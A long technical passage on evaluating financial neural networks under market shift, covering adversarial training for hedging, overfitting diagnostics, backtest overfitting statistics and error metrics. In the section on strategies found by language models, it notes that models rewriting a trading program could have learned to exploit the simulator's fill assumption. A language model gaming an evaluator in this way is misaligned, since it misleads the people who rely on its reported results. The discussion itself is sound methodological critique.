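Training against a budget of 0.1 raised the loss by about 3% when there was no attack but nearly halved it at a budget of 0.5. If the 4.32 in the last column is close to the third network's highest possible loss on any test set within the budget, then that network would lose no more than about 4.32 on the test set where the ordinary network lost 8.07. Nearly half of the ordinary network's loss on that test set was therefore avoidable.

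### How much of the gain is relief from overfitting

He and colleagues also varied the number of training paths and tested every network on a million new paths without an attack.

| Training paths | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Best budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6.21 | 2.86 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.00 | 2.55 | 1.0 |
| 20,000 | 2.20 | 2.11 | 0.1 |
| 50,000 | 1.977 | 1.971 | 0.03 |
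| 100,000 | 1.950 | 1.947 | 0.005 |

The fall from 6.21 to 2.86 is the largest improvement in the table, but it involved no market shift, because the test paths came from the same Heston model as the training paths. With only 5,000 training paths, the ordinary network overfitted to their quirks. Adversarial training kept changing the paths, which made those quirks less useful. With 100,000 paths there was little overfitting to prevent, and the two methods had nearly the same results.

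The best budget supports the same conclusion. He and colleagues chose it using validation paths from the same model, and it generally shrank as the training set grew. They explain that a small sample lies further from the true distribution, so the attack has to move it further to cover the gap. This is a good reason to use adversarial training when data is scarce, but it concerns sampling error rather than a change in the market.

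They then changed the Heston parameters at random by up to 10%, found almost the same pattern of results, and interpreted this as robustness to shifts. But a 10% change in the long-run variance only moves volatility from 0.20 to about 0.19 or 0.21, so the shifted test set was almost the same as a matched one. A network that overfits less will do better on both, so evidence of robustness would have to be a smaller shift gap.

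A harder test suggests that overfitting isn't the whole explanation. He et al. fitted a simpler price model to each of five large US companies and trained networks on 100,000 paths with fixed parameters. They then tested the networks on paths with the same parameters (matched) and on paths whose parameters varied widely at every step (shifted). The loss was entropic risk, which gives large losses exponentially more weight. For Berkshire Hathaway, adversarial training reduced the loss from 0.635 to 0.503 on shifted paths, but only from 0.136 to 0.135 on matched ones. Across the five companies, the reduction ranged from 7% to 21% on shifted paths and from 0.4% to 6% on matched ones.

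Ordinary training on the widely varying paths worked even better, with a loss of 0.308 for Berkshire Hathaway. It also beat adversarial training on the fixed-parameter paths for three of the other four companies. If a developer can describe the expected shift, simulating it may help more than defending against a general attack.

### The test on March 2020

He and colleagues also tested networks on real prices from March 9, 2020, after fitting the price models to earlier data. The option was an Asian put, which pays the amount by which the average price over the month falls below the starting price. With the fixed-parameter training data, adversarial training reduced the loss for all five companies. The loss fell most for Microsoft, from 4.34 to 0.56 on a stock price scaled to start at 10.

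A loss of 4.34 from the option alone would have required Microsoft's average price to be 43% below its starting price. The shares fell much less than that, so most of the loss must have come from the ordinary network's own trades. However, the test used only one price path per company, and all five paths covered the same weeks of the same crash, so they are closer to one observation than to five.

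A larger test used 300 windows of 30 days between March 2020 and September 2021. With fixed-parameter training data, adversarial training again did best for all five companies. But when the training data already had widely varying parameters, adding adversarial training made the results slightly worse for all five, although it had improved them for three in the single-path test. The 300 windows overlap so much that they contain only about a dozen separate 30-day periods, and most of them come after the crash.

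### Adding a change in the mix of paths

Moving paths is an inefficient way to represent some shifts. Suppose the share of crisis paths rises from 2% in training to 30%. To imitate this, the attack would have to turn 28% of all paths from calm to crisis. If each had to move by 10, the distance with p = 2 would be √(0.28 · 10²) = 5.3, far above the budgets in these experiments.

Schneider, Looser and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets*, propose a method called WRAP that can also change how much each path counts. It has a budget ε for moving paths and a second budget τ for reweighting them. The second budget limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the weights change:

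Σ ŵₙ · ln(ŵₙ / wₙ) ≤ τ,

where wₙ is a path's old weight and ŵₙ its new one. Raising the crisis share from 2% to 30% uses 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.02) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.98) = 0.58 of this budget, which is within the range that Schneider and colleagues tried. Reweighting still can't supply paths that the data lacks. Moving paths can create new ones, but only close to those that already exist.

For small budgets, they prove that the worst-case loss is approximately

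L + ε · Υ + σ · √(2τ).

L is the ordinary average loss, Υ measures how strongly the loss responds to small price changes, and σ is the standard deviation of the losses across paths. Training against both budgets therefore favours hedges whose losses are less sensitive to small price changes and vary less across paths.

WRAP first gives more weight to the paths with the highest losses, then moves the paths along their gradients. A multistep version builds on the attack by He and colleagues and rescales the moves after every step to match the budget, which avoids the projection problem. The developer can also give recent training data more weight, independently of the attack.

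Schneider and colleagues tested WRAP on a simulated market that changed over eight periods. Long-run volatility rose from 0.2 to 0.4, and the stock's average return also rose. They trained on the first five periods, chose the budgets on the sixth and tested on the last two. The table shows the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes in the eighth period.

| Training method | All data weighted equally | Recent data weighted more |
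|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.99 | 8.71 |
| Reweighting only | 8.13 | 7.92 |
| Moving paths only | 7.81 | 7.77 |
| WRAP (both) | 7.27 | 7.22 |

With equal weights, WRAP reduced the loss by 19%. The average loss barely changed, from 4.53 with ordinary training to 4.57 with WRAP, so the improvement came from the worst outcomes. Their distance from the average fell by about 40%, from 4.46 to 2.70.

Overfitting probably explains only a small part of this. When the market did not change, reweighting brought no improvement and moving paths reduced the loss by 2.4%. The networks for the changing market were trained on 20,000 paths, and with a training set of that size, He and colleagues found a gain of only about 4% on matched data.

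The test was still fairly favourable to WRAP. The sixth period had already changed in the same direction as the test periods, so it showed which budgets would suit them. Volatility also rose gradually, from about 0.33 in the last training period to 0.40 in the final test, whereas a real crash can double volatility within days. With trading costs of 0.5%, WRAP's gain fell to 6.6%, and moving paths alone did worse than ordinary training.

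The results were weaker still on paths simulated from models of real stocks. Schneider and colleagues fitted models to the same five companies for 2008–2019 (training), 2020–2023 (validation) and 2024–2025 (testing). Two versions of the training data for each company gave ten comparisons. Reweighting alone did worse than ordinary training in all ten, and moving paths alone did worse in nine. WRAP did better than ordinary training in six. In three of the other four, the validation data favoured ordinary training, so a developer would have known not to use WRAP. All five stocks were less volatile in the test period than in the validation period, so the experiment did not test performance in a crisis.

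### Whether the worst case is plausible

A common objection to worst-case tests is that no real market would produce the data they find, so training against such data could make a bank pay for protection it doesn't need. The usual reply is that the budget keeps the test data close to the original data, but whether it does depends on what the budget measures.

With p = 2, the budget limits the root-mean-square distance that the paths move, so a single path can still move a long way. With 100,000 paths and a budget of 0.1, one path could move by about 32 if the others stayed still. A tester can prevent this by also capping how far each path moves.

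The budget also limits price levels rather than daily changes. If an attack alternately raises and lowers the daily price by 0.3, each price shifts by only 0.3, but each daily change shifts by 0.6. This raises the variance of daily changes by about a third if the shifts are unrelated to the original changes. Something similar may happen in practice, since Schneider and colleagues found that their attack mainly made prices fluctuate more along the way and had little effect on the final price.

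He and colleagues checked whether the perturbed paths were plausible by comparing the covariances between prices on different days before and after the attack. At a budget of 0.3, the covariance matrix changed by 2.4, or 0.6% of its original size of about 386. At budgets below 0.1, autocorrelations changed by less than 0.005. They concluded that the perturbed paths were close to the originals. But the zigzag in the example would change the covariance matrix by only about 2.7, so it would be hard to detect with this check. A tester should also compare the daily changes, including their variance, their largest values and how often they reverse direction.

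Another problem is that the attack uses hindsight. It calculates the gradients from the whole path, so it can change the price on day 5 because of what happens on day 20. Real traders can't do this, and the Wasserstein distance doesn't rule it out.

A tester can set a more realistic budget by basing it on history. Schneider and colleagues suggest measuring how fast a market changes with rolling estimates of the distance between distributions. The tester can then report the loss at several budgets around the historical level and attack a standard hedge with the same budgets. If the standard hedge loses just as much, the test set may just be hard.

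If a network fails on paths that pass these checks, the weakness is real. A good result is weaker evidence of robustness, because the optimiser may have missed the worst case. For example, at a budget of 0.5, one version of the attack by He and colleagues raised the ordinary network's loss to 7.54, while a version that adjusted the size and direction of each move separately raised it to 8.07.

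## Training and choosing the model: telling overfitting from failure under shift

Once the test sets are ready, the tester trains the network in many passes over the training data, called epochs. Every few epochs, the tester measures the average loss on the training data, a matched set and a shifted set. Plots of these losses against the epoch, known as learning curves, help the tester tell whether the network is overfitting or failing because of the shift.

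### Three patterns in the learning curves

The table gives invented average errors for three pricing networks at three points in training.

| Pattern | Epoch | Training | Matched | Shifted | Overfitting gap | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain overfitting | 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| | 50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| | 200 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
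| Pure shift failure | 10 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 2.10 | 0.01 | 1.59 |
| | 50 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.60 | 0.01 | 1.49 |
| | 200 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.53 | 0.01 | 1.50 |
| Diverging losses | 10 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.30 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| | 50 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| | 200 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.80 | 0.01 | 1.77 |

In plain overfitting, the training loss keeps falling after epoch 50 while the matched loss rises from 0.30 to 0.45. The shifted loss rises by almost the same amount, so the shift isn't causing the rise. A tester without a matched set would have seen only the 0.47 gap between training and shifted loss, and might have blamed the shift.

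Overfitting has three standard remedies. Early stopping keeps the weights from the epoch with the lowest loss on held-out data, here epoch 50. Regularisation discourages the network from fitting quirks of the training data, for example by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. More training data makes the quirks of any one example matter less. All three would lower both the matched and the shifted loss.

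In the pure shift failure, the matched loss is still falling at epoch 200, so there is no overfitting for early stopping to correct. More data from the same range would not help much either, but examples from the shifted range would. Regularisation changes how the network extrapolates, so its effect is hard to predict.

When the losses diverge, ordinary early stopping selects the wrong epoch. The matched loss is lowest at epoch 200, where the shifted loss is twice what it was at epoch 50. This can happen because, as in the call example, a slope error that is barely visible inside the training range grows large beyond it. Late in training, a network can therefore remove tiny errors near the edge of that range while making its extrapolation much worse. A forecasting network can do something similar by learning a pattern that holds only on calm days.

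Stopping at epoch 50 would halve the shifted loss and add only 0.08 to the matched loss. But the tester would have used the shifted set to choose the epoch, so they would need another shifted set to measure the result. Regularisation or more data near the edge might also steady the slope. Since a single training run can produce any of these patterns by chance, the tester should repeat the run before choosing a remedy.

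### Choosing the validation data

A developer uses validation data, which is held out from training, to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. The mix of regimes in this data affects which network the developer chooses. Suppose network A has an average loss of 1.0 on calm days and 5.0 on crisis days, while network B has 1.2 and 3.0. If 2% of validation days are crisis days, A's average loss is 1.08 and B's is 1.24, so the developer would choose A. B has the lower average loss once crisis days exceed about 9% of the total. The developer should therefore decide in advance how much weight to give each regime, rather than accept the mix in the validation period.

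For a 2026 trading competition, Neagu, Khan and Kosseim (2026), in *CLaC @ FinMMEval 2026 Task 3*, trained networks to decide each day whether to buy Bitcoin, bet against it or stay out. Their training data ended in 2022. They tried 180 settings for each of four learning algorithms, stopped training when the validation Sharpe ratio stopped improving, and entered the network with the highest validation Sharpe ratio. Bitcoin rose 289% in the validation period, from January 2023 to August 2024, then fell 34% in the test period, from August 2025 to April 2026. The chosen network's Sharpe ratio fell from 2.11 in validation to −0.55 in the test, where it lost 23%. A network trained with another algorithm had a lower validation Sharpe ratio, 1.87, but gained 1.6% in the test.

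Neagu and colleagues attribute the drop to the change from a rising market to a falling one. Much of it came from the market, since the Sharpe ratio of holding Bitcoin fell from 1.95 to −0.87. The chosen network beat that by 0.16 in validation and by 0.32 in the test, so its advantage over holding Bitcoin did not shrink. But a network could do well in the validation period just by staying invested, so validation gave little evidence of which network would do well in a falling market. The difference between the two networks in the test may be luck, because a Sharpe ratio measured over about 250 days has a standard error of about 1.

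Another of the four algorithms gained 256,989% on the training data but only 190% in validation, less than holding Bitcoin would have earned. That looks like severe overfitting, and it appeared before the market turned. However, the validation period also differed from the training years, so measuring the overfitting properly would require a matched set from the training years. Neagu and colleagues suggest validating on several successive periods that include both rising and falling markets, which they did not have time to do.

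### Tuning across several regimes at once

Le Grice (2026), in *Tabular Deep Learning for Algorithmic Trading*, used three validation years: 2022, when US stocks fell, and 2023 and 2024, when they rose. The models predicted which of about 300 large US stocks would be in the best or worst tenth the next day. For each validation year, Le Grice trained on all the data from 2015 up to that year. An automatic search then tried 30 settings per model and scored each one on all three years together:

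score = 0.4 · (r / 0.15) + 0.4 · (s / 1.5) − 0.2 · (d / 0.10) − penalties,

where r is the average annual return, s the average Sharpe ratio and d the average drawdown (the largest fall from a peak). The penalties grow with the square of the worst year's loss, so one good year can't easily make up for a bad one. For example, returns of 40%, 40% and −10% add 0.62 to the score through r, but the penalty for the losing year takes away 0.67. Steady returns of 10% add 0.27 with no penalty, so the search would prefer them, other things being equal. A loss of more than 20% in any year costs a further 10 points, which effectively rules the setting out.

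Le Grice then retrained each model on 2015–2024 data and tested it on 2025 data. The table shows annual returns. XGBoost combines many decision trees, while TabNet and FT-Transformer are neural networks designed for tables of data.

| Model | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −6.2% | −13.5% | −8.6% | −5.7% |
| Ordinary neural network | 2.6% | −0.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
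| TabNet | 7.6% | 2.1% | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| FT-Transformer | 16.0% | 2.6% | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| XGBoost | 9.0% | 8.0% | 29.1% | 33.6% |
| XGBoost and TabNet combined | 5.9% | 3.6% | 26.0% | 51.3% |
| S&P 500 | −19.0% | 26.0% | 25.3% | 18.0% |

The combined model had a Sharpe ratio of 2.44, and Le Grice takes this as evidence that tuning across regimes helps a model generalise. But Le Grice doesn't compare these models with the same models tuned on a single year, so the tuning may not be the reason. Making money in every validation year also wasn't a reliable guide to performance in 2025. TabNet and FT-Transformer did so and then earned less in 2025 than the ordinary network, which had lost money in 2023. The combined model's return after adjusting for market movements has a p-value of 0.011, but that model was the best of six, and multiplying by six to allow for this gives 0.066.

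Le Grice also added random noise to the inputs. At the smallest level, 5% of each input's standard deviation, the combined model's Sharpe ratio fell from 2.44 to 1.13. It was 1.53 at the 10% level and 0.04 at 20%. Le Grice describes this as slow degradation followed by collapse, but the Sharpe ratio fell by more than half at the smallest noise level, which suggests that part of the original figure was luck.

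Tuning across regimes is still sensible. A fair test would give both methods the same number of trials, repeat each with several random seeds, and compare them on more than one later period.

### Variation between random seeds

A random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Networks that differ only in their seed often have nearly the same matched loss, because the same data constrains them all, but their predictions can differ outside that data. For example, when Zhang and Lee trained a network to reweight price paths, its errors on one option varied widely between training runs.

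Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, found a related problem in networks that predict credit card defaults and stock returns. They varied the seeds and other settings, then used the SHAP method to estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. The networks made similar predictions but weighted the inputs differently. This result concerns explanations rather than losses under shift, but it suggests how networks with similar predictions on ordinary data could diverge in a crisis. For example, if the VIX and the extra yield on corporate bonds always rise together in training, one network may rely mainly on the VIX and another on the extra yield. If a central bank then buys corporate bonds during a crash, the extra yield falls while the VIX stays high, and the two networks' forecasts diverge.

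The tester should therefore train each design with several seeds and record the matched and shifted losses for each run. Suppose ten runs of one design all have matched losses near 0.03, but their shifted losses average 1.53 with a standard deviation of 0.40. The standard error of that average is 0.40/√10, or about 0.13. If the tester compared two equally good designs with this spread using one seed each, their shifted losses would differ by 0.4 or more about half the time.

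Choosing the seed with the lowest shifted loss would also mislead. The lowest of the ten losses would typically be around 0.9, but that seed may not do well under a different shift. The tester should report the spread of losses if the bank will use a single network, or test the averaged output as one model if the bank will average all ten.

### Overfitting by search

Choosing the best of many seeds, settings or strategies can lead to overfitting even if no single network has fitted its training data too closely, because the best result is partly due to luck. Finance researchers call this backtest overfitting. A backtest simulates how a strategy would have performed on past prices.

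Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how large the effect is. Over one year, the measured Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. Let z(p) be the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The expected best result among M independent strategies of this kind is then approximately

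0.423 · z(1 − 1/M) + 0.577 · z(1 − 1/(2.718 · M)).

This gives 1.57 for ten strategies and about 3.25 for 1,000. The winner's expected Sharpe ratio in the following year is still zero.

A longer history helps, because the figure is divided by the square root of the number of years. Over five years, the best of 1,000 strategies would show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.46 by chance. Bailey and colleagues warn that with five years of data, trying more than 45 independent strategies almost guarantees finding one with a Sharpe ratio of 1 by chance alone. The formula assumes the strategies are independent, so it overstates the effect when many of them are nearly the same.

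The formula also gives a benchmark for the Bitcoin result. If the 180 settings for one algorithm had been independent strategies with no skill, the best would have had a Sharpe ratio of about 2.0 over the 457 validation days. The chosen network's was 2.11. This doesn't prove that the result was luck, since many settings were probably similar and the rising market helped any network that bought Bitcoin, but it does make the validation score alone weak evidence of skill.

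### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, developed a way to check whether the winner of a search keeps its advantage on other data. The probability of backtest overfitting is the chance that the best strategy in one part of the history ranks below the median in the rest. The procedure in fynance's *pbo*, a function in a software library for financial research, estimates it from the returns of every strategy tried:

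1. Cut the history into 16 consecutive blocks.
2. Choose eight blocks for selecting a strategy and keep the other eight for checking it. There are 16!/(8! · 8!) = 12,870 ways to do this.
3. For each split, find the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio on the selection blocks.
4. Rank that strategy among all M strategies on the checking blocks, from 1 for the worst to M for the best, and divide its rank by M + 1.
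5. Count the share of splits in which the result is at or below one half.

For example, if nine strategies compete and the winner on the selection blocks comes third from last on the checking blocks, its relative rank is 3/10 = 0.3, and the split counts as overfitting. The estimate is close to zero when one strategy is consistently better than the others, and about 0.5 on average when all are random. It can exceed 0.5 if every strategy earns about the same over the whole history, because one that did well in half the blocks must then have done badly in the others.

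### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The deflated Sharpe ratio, from Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, adjusts the winner's result for the number of trials and for returns that aren't normally distributed. Despite its name, it is a probability. If S is the winner's daily Sharpe ratio over T days, then

deflated Sharpe ratio = N( (S − S₀) · √(T − 1) / √(1 − g · S + (k − 1) · S²/4) ).

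S₀, the best daily Sharpe ratio expected from luck, is the formula for M strategies multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios in the search. The skewness g is negative if large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis k is high if extreme returns are common. Researchers often require a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95.

Suppose the best strategy in a search has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69 over five years, and the expected best from luck alone is 1.21. If returns are close to normal, the strategy is (1.69 − 1.21) · √5 = 1.07 standard errors above that level. Its deflated Sharpe ratio is N(1.07), or 0.86, which isn't high enough to rule out luck.

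### Why these statistics miss an absent regime

Both statistics use only the returns in the history. If none of the 16 blocks contains a crisis, all 12,870 splits compare one set of calm blocks with another.

A strategy that sells insurance against crashes might gain an average of 0.04% on calm days, with a standard deviation of 0.2%, giving it an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.2. Over five calm years, the luckiest of 1,000 strategies with no skill would be expected to reach only 1.46. The strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio would be above 0.999, and its probability of overfitting would be near zero. If it then lost 25% in a crash, that would erase about two and a half years of gains. Both statistics would still be correct for calm markets, where the strategy really was the best one. The correction for skewness couldn't help because the history contained no large loss.

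If one block contains a crash, that block is among the checking blocks in half of the splits. Those 6,435 splits provide little evidence about crises because they all contain the same crash, averaged with seven calmer blocks. A tester still needs a separate shifted test set.

### Strategies found by language models

A language model can propose and test trading strategies much faster than a person, which makes overfitting by search more likely. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, built a system that records every strategy a model tests, so the number of trials doesn't depend on the researcher's memory. The model can build strategies only from approved inputs, none of which contain future data.

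In the main experiment, a language model proposed 100 strategies for large US stocks using data from 2017 to 2021. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks in equal amounts. The best of the 102 recorded trials was expected to reach 1.21 by luck alone, and the deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, as calculated above. From 2022 to 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18, compared with 0.60 for holding all the stocks. Luck in the search could explain most of the drop without any shift, although the later period also had a different mix of regimes.

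The probability of backtest overfitting was 0.01 here, too low to suggest a problem. Most of the competing strategies lost money, so the winner could keep its high rank and still earn very little. In a second experiment with funds covering several asset classes, the probability was 0.80, and the chosen strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.37 to −0.23. Gencay also deliberately included a strategy that used the next day's return. It passed with a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00, because correcting for the number of trials does not detect leaked data.

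A strategy that fails these tests may still be good. Gencay repeated a shorter search five times, and all five winners made money in the later period, although none had a deflated Sharpe ratio above 0.29. A strategy whose true Sharpe ratio is 0.6 needs about 11 years of new data before its results are two standard errors above zero.

In *MadEvolve*, Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues (2026) got much better results with language models that repeatedly rewrote a Bitcoin trading program. They trained the program's forecasting model on data from 2022 and 2023, selected programs on data from 2024 and tested on data from January to October 2025. After 335 rewrites of both the forecast's inputs and the trading rules, simulated profit rose from $83,000 to $1.85 million on the 2024 validation data and from $47,000 to $724,000 on the 2025 test data.

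They also plotted validation and test profit after each step of the search, which gives a learning curve for the search. The validation curve could not fall, because the search kept the best program so far. If the search had been fitting noise, the test curve would have stayed flat or fallen. It rose overall, with a few brief drops below zero. Still, the best program kept only about half of its daily profit from validation to test data, compared with about 73% for the original program, so some overfitting was likely.

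Kvasiuk and colleagues conclude that the gains are real, and luck in the search is unlikely to explain such a large rise. But the results for both periods came from the same simulator, which assumes that an order trades in full whenever the market passes its price. The language models could have learned to exploit that assumption. Kvasiuk and colleagues also acknowledge that the market regime could change outside the periods they used.

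Combining several checks into a single score doesn't solve these problems either. Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026), in *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, combined the deflated Sharpe ratio, the probability of backtest overfitting and three other checks, including one for stability across periods. The score, which their company uses in its product, separated skilled strategies from lucky ones very well in simulated markets, but hardly better than the deflated Sharpe ratio alone. On unseen real data, its rank correlation with later performance was 0.013, practically zero. The strategies in that test had little skill to detect, so the result doesn't show that the score is useless. Santoni and colleagues also warn against using such a score to guide a search, because the search would then select strategies for passing the check.

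### Looking at the results again and again

A researcher who checks a strategy every day and stops as soon as the result looks significant has many chances to mistake luck for a real advantage. Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*, simulated 24 trading rules with no real advantage. When the rules were tested repeatedly at the usual 5% level, at least one passed in 94.5% of the simulations.

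Their alternative is a ledger that starts before the evidence arrives. The researcher freezes each rule and stores a digital fingerprint of its code and settings, so any later change counts as a new rule. Each rule also receives a share π of a fixed budget for false approvals. Its evidence starts at 1, and every later day multiplies it by

1 + λ · Y,

where Y is the day's return after costs, scaled and limited to between −1 and 1, and λ is a bet size fixed in advance. The rule passes once its evidence reaches 1/(α · π), where α is the accepted chance of any false approval. With 24 equal shares and α = 5%, the threshold is 480. A rule with no advantage has at most a 1 in 480 chance of ever reaching it, so the chance that any of the 24 does is at most 24/480 = 5%, however often the researcher looks.

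In the same simulations, the ledger approved no false rules, but it was slow to approve a real one. When Benhamou and colleagues gave one rule a real advantage of about 14% a year, the ledger approved it in 70% of simulations, typically after about nine years.

Approval doesn't show that a rule will keep working, as they point out, and it provides little evidence about how the rule would perform in a regime that has not occurred since it entered the ledger. Because Y is limited, a crash that costs ten times the scale counts the same as a loss equal to the scale, so a rule could pass despite a ruinous day. The tester has to examine the full losses separately.

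### How a shifted test set becomes training data

The same problem affects a shifted test set whenever a developer looks at the result, changes the network and tests again. The developer is then using information about the crisis to design the network, even though the training set contains no crisis data.

Some of the apparent improvement is luck. Suppose a developer tries 50 versions of a network, each with a true loss of 1.50 on shifted data. The test contains few crises, so the measured losses vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.20. The lowest measured loss would be about 1.05, a 30% improvement that would disappear on new data from the same kind of crisis.

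The developer may also make real improvements that work for only one shift. If the test set always adds jumps of 20%, the developer might add an input that detects such jumps. The network would handle new examples of that shift better, but might do no better when trading volume falls sharply. A larger test set with the same jumps would reduce the effect of luck on the results but would not reveal this problem.

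Past crises are hard to use as unseen test data because researchers already know what happened in them. Bailey and colleagues point out in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* that this knowledge can influence a strategy even if the researcher never opens the held-out data. For example, anyone who designs a hedging network today knows that volatility jumped in March 2020. One solution is to wait for new data. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers who presented a strategy at a conference and said they would publish its results on new data six months later. For simulated tests, a colleague can choose the generator and its parameters without telling the developer.

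A tester can combine these precautions in a simple protocol:

1. Before training, write down the claim, the loss, the largest acceptable error and the number of seeds. Divide the shifted data by whole episodes or generators into a development set and a sealed set. For example, use the 2008 crash and one jump model for development, and seal the 2020 crash and a different generator. Seal a matched set as well, so that the final shift gap doesn't depend on data used for choosing the network.
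2. Use the development set as often as needed, but have the software log every trial, including failed and abandoned ones. Each entry should give the code version, settings, seed, data version, and matched and shifted losses.
3. Choose the final design by a rule set in advance, such as the lowest average shifted loss among designs whose matched loss is below 0.05.
4. Freeze the code and the weights for every seed, store a fingerprint of them, and open the sealed sets once.
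5. Report the result together with the number of trials, even if the network fails. If anyone then changes the network in response, the sealed sets become development data, and the next claim needs new ones.

A bank may want to retrain the chosen design on all its data, including the sealed crises, before using it. This is often sensible because crisis examples are scarce. But the result from the sealed set applies only to the frozen network, and the bank has no untouched crisis left to test the retrained one.

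## Measuring the failure and its uncertainty

When the tester opens the sealed test sets and runs the network on them, each contract or forecast produces an error. These errors look better or worse depending on the units and on how hard the test set would be for any method. What the tester can learn from them about the next crisis depends mainly on how many separate crises the test contains.

### What to report

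The tester should report the average loss in each regime, the shift gap and the tail loss, which is the average of the worst 5% of losses in a regime. If a test contains 50 crisis days, the tail loss comes from only two or three of them, so the tester should also list those days.

The largest error is a poor substitute for the tail loss because it grows with the size of the test set. Van den Berg uses the approximation that the largest of M independent, normally distributed errors is about √(2 · ln M) standard deviations. That is 3.7 standard deviations for 1,000 contracts and 5.3 for a million, even if the network is equally accurate on both sets.

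The choice of units can change which errors look worst. The table shows four errors of the straight-line call network at a volatility of 0.6. The last column gives the change in volatility that would move the true price by as much as the error.

| Call | Error in price | Error as a share of the price | Error in volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, strike 80 | −1.06 | −3.2% | −0.033 |
| One year, strike 100 | +0.18 | +0.8% | +0.005 |
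| One year, strike 120 | −0.87 | −5.1% | −0.022 |
| Three months, strike 120 | −1.43 | −26% | −0.08 |

Among the one-year calls, the one with a strike of 80 has the largest errors in price and volatility, but the one with a strike of 120 has the largest percentage error. A bank needs the error in price to know how much money it could lose. The other two columns make it easier to compare cheap options with expensive ones.

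*Deep Learning Models for Fractional Option Pricing* (2026) compares network prices with benchmark prices from a statistical model, period by period. For the COVID-19 shock, the benchmark was 6.80 for a call and 3.60 for a put. A simple network priced both about 5.23 above the benchmark, an error of 77% for the call and 145% for the put. This network had closely matched the benchmark's estimate of the Hurst exponent, which measures how long price trends persist. A second network matched that estimate less closely but came nearer to the benchmark prices. The tester should therefore measure the error in the output the bank will use.

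The choice of contracts also affects the measured error. *A hybrid wavelet-based physics-informed neural network for portfolio management* (2026) reports a network's percentage errors in six market scenarios. Most were below 2%, but some reached about 10% in difficult scenarios such as crashes and frequent jumps. The test used only four contracts, and none was out of the money (worthless if exercised immediately). Out-of-the-money options are cheaper, so the percentage errors on them could have been much larger.

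Scale also matters when measuring errors in volatility forecasts. In *Network Time Series Models for Multivariate Volatility Forecasting* (2026), the largest absolute error in the one-day forecasts fell on March 12, 2020, during the crash. If a forecast is half the true volatility, its squared error is 0.0025 when the true volatility is 0.1 and 0.09 when it is 0.6, which is 36 times as large for the same proportional mistake. *Volatility Forecasting Using Similarity-based Parameter Correction and Aggregated Shock Information* (2024) argues that squared error is therefore an unfair measure of forecasts made in turbulent markets.

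A common alternative is QLIKE, which depends only on the ratio of the true volatility y to the forecast ŷ. *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility* (2026) uses the form

QLIKE = y²/ŷ² − ln(y²/ŷ²) − 1.

A forecast of half the true volatility has a QLIKE score of 1.61 in either regime, while a forecast of twice the true volatility scores only 0.64. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) objects that QLIKE favours forecasts that are too high. It does give the higher forecast a better score when two forecasts are wrong by the same factor. But the true average variance still has the lowest expected QLIKE, so a forecaster gains nothing by aiming too high. QLIKE suits comparisons between regimes, but it can't replace the loss in money.

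### Comparing with the attainable loss

A raw shift gap also includes any extra error that arises because returns are harder to forecast in a crisis. Suppose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1% in calm markets and 3% in a crisis, and a network's forecasts have the average squared errors in the table.

| Method | Calm | Crisis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.98 | 9.60 | 8.62 |
| Always forecasting zero | 1.00 | 9.00 | 8.00 |
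| Difference | −0.02 | +0.60 | 0.62 |

The network's error rises almost tenfold, but most of the rise would have happened to any forecaster. The last row shows the network's own failure by comparing it with a forecast of zero. The network was slightly better than that forecast in calm markets and about 7% worse in the crisis.

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under real-world shifts, separates the two effects by keeping the test set fixed and changing the training data. In one example, networks trained to find heads of wheat in photographs of European fields scored 49.6% on photographs of North American fields. Networks whose training data also included some North American photographs scored 63.3% on the same test set. Because the test set was the same, its difficulty can't explain the 13.7-point difference.

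For a pricing or forecasting network, there are three main ways to estimate the attainable loss:

- **An exact formula.** The attainable loss is then zero, or equal to the simulation noise if simulated prices stand in for a formula.
- **A simple baseline.** A forecast of zero, yesterday's volatility or a GARCH model costs little to run. A better method may exist, so the baseline's loss is only an upper limit on the attainable loss.
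- **A network trained on the rare regime.** This works well with a simulator, which can produce as many crisis examples as the training needs. With real data, the tester has to train on other crises, and a network trained on 50 crisis days may do worse than the original.

The baseline's inputs must not reveal the value it is meant to predict. *Neural networks for option pricing and hedging* (2019), a review of the field, points out that the Black–Scholes formula has no pricing error if its input is each option's own implied volatility, because that volatility is calculated from the price. A fair pricing baseline could use the previous day's implied volatility. For hedging, an option's own implied volatility is a legitimate input, since it doesn't reveal the future stock price.

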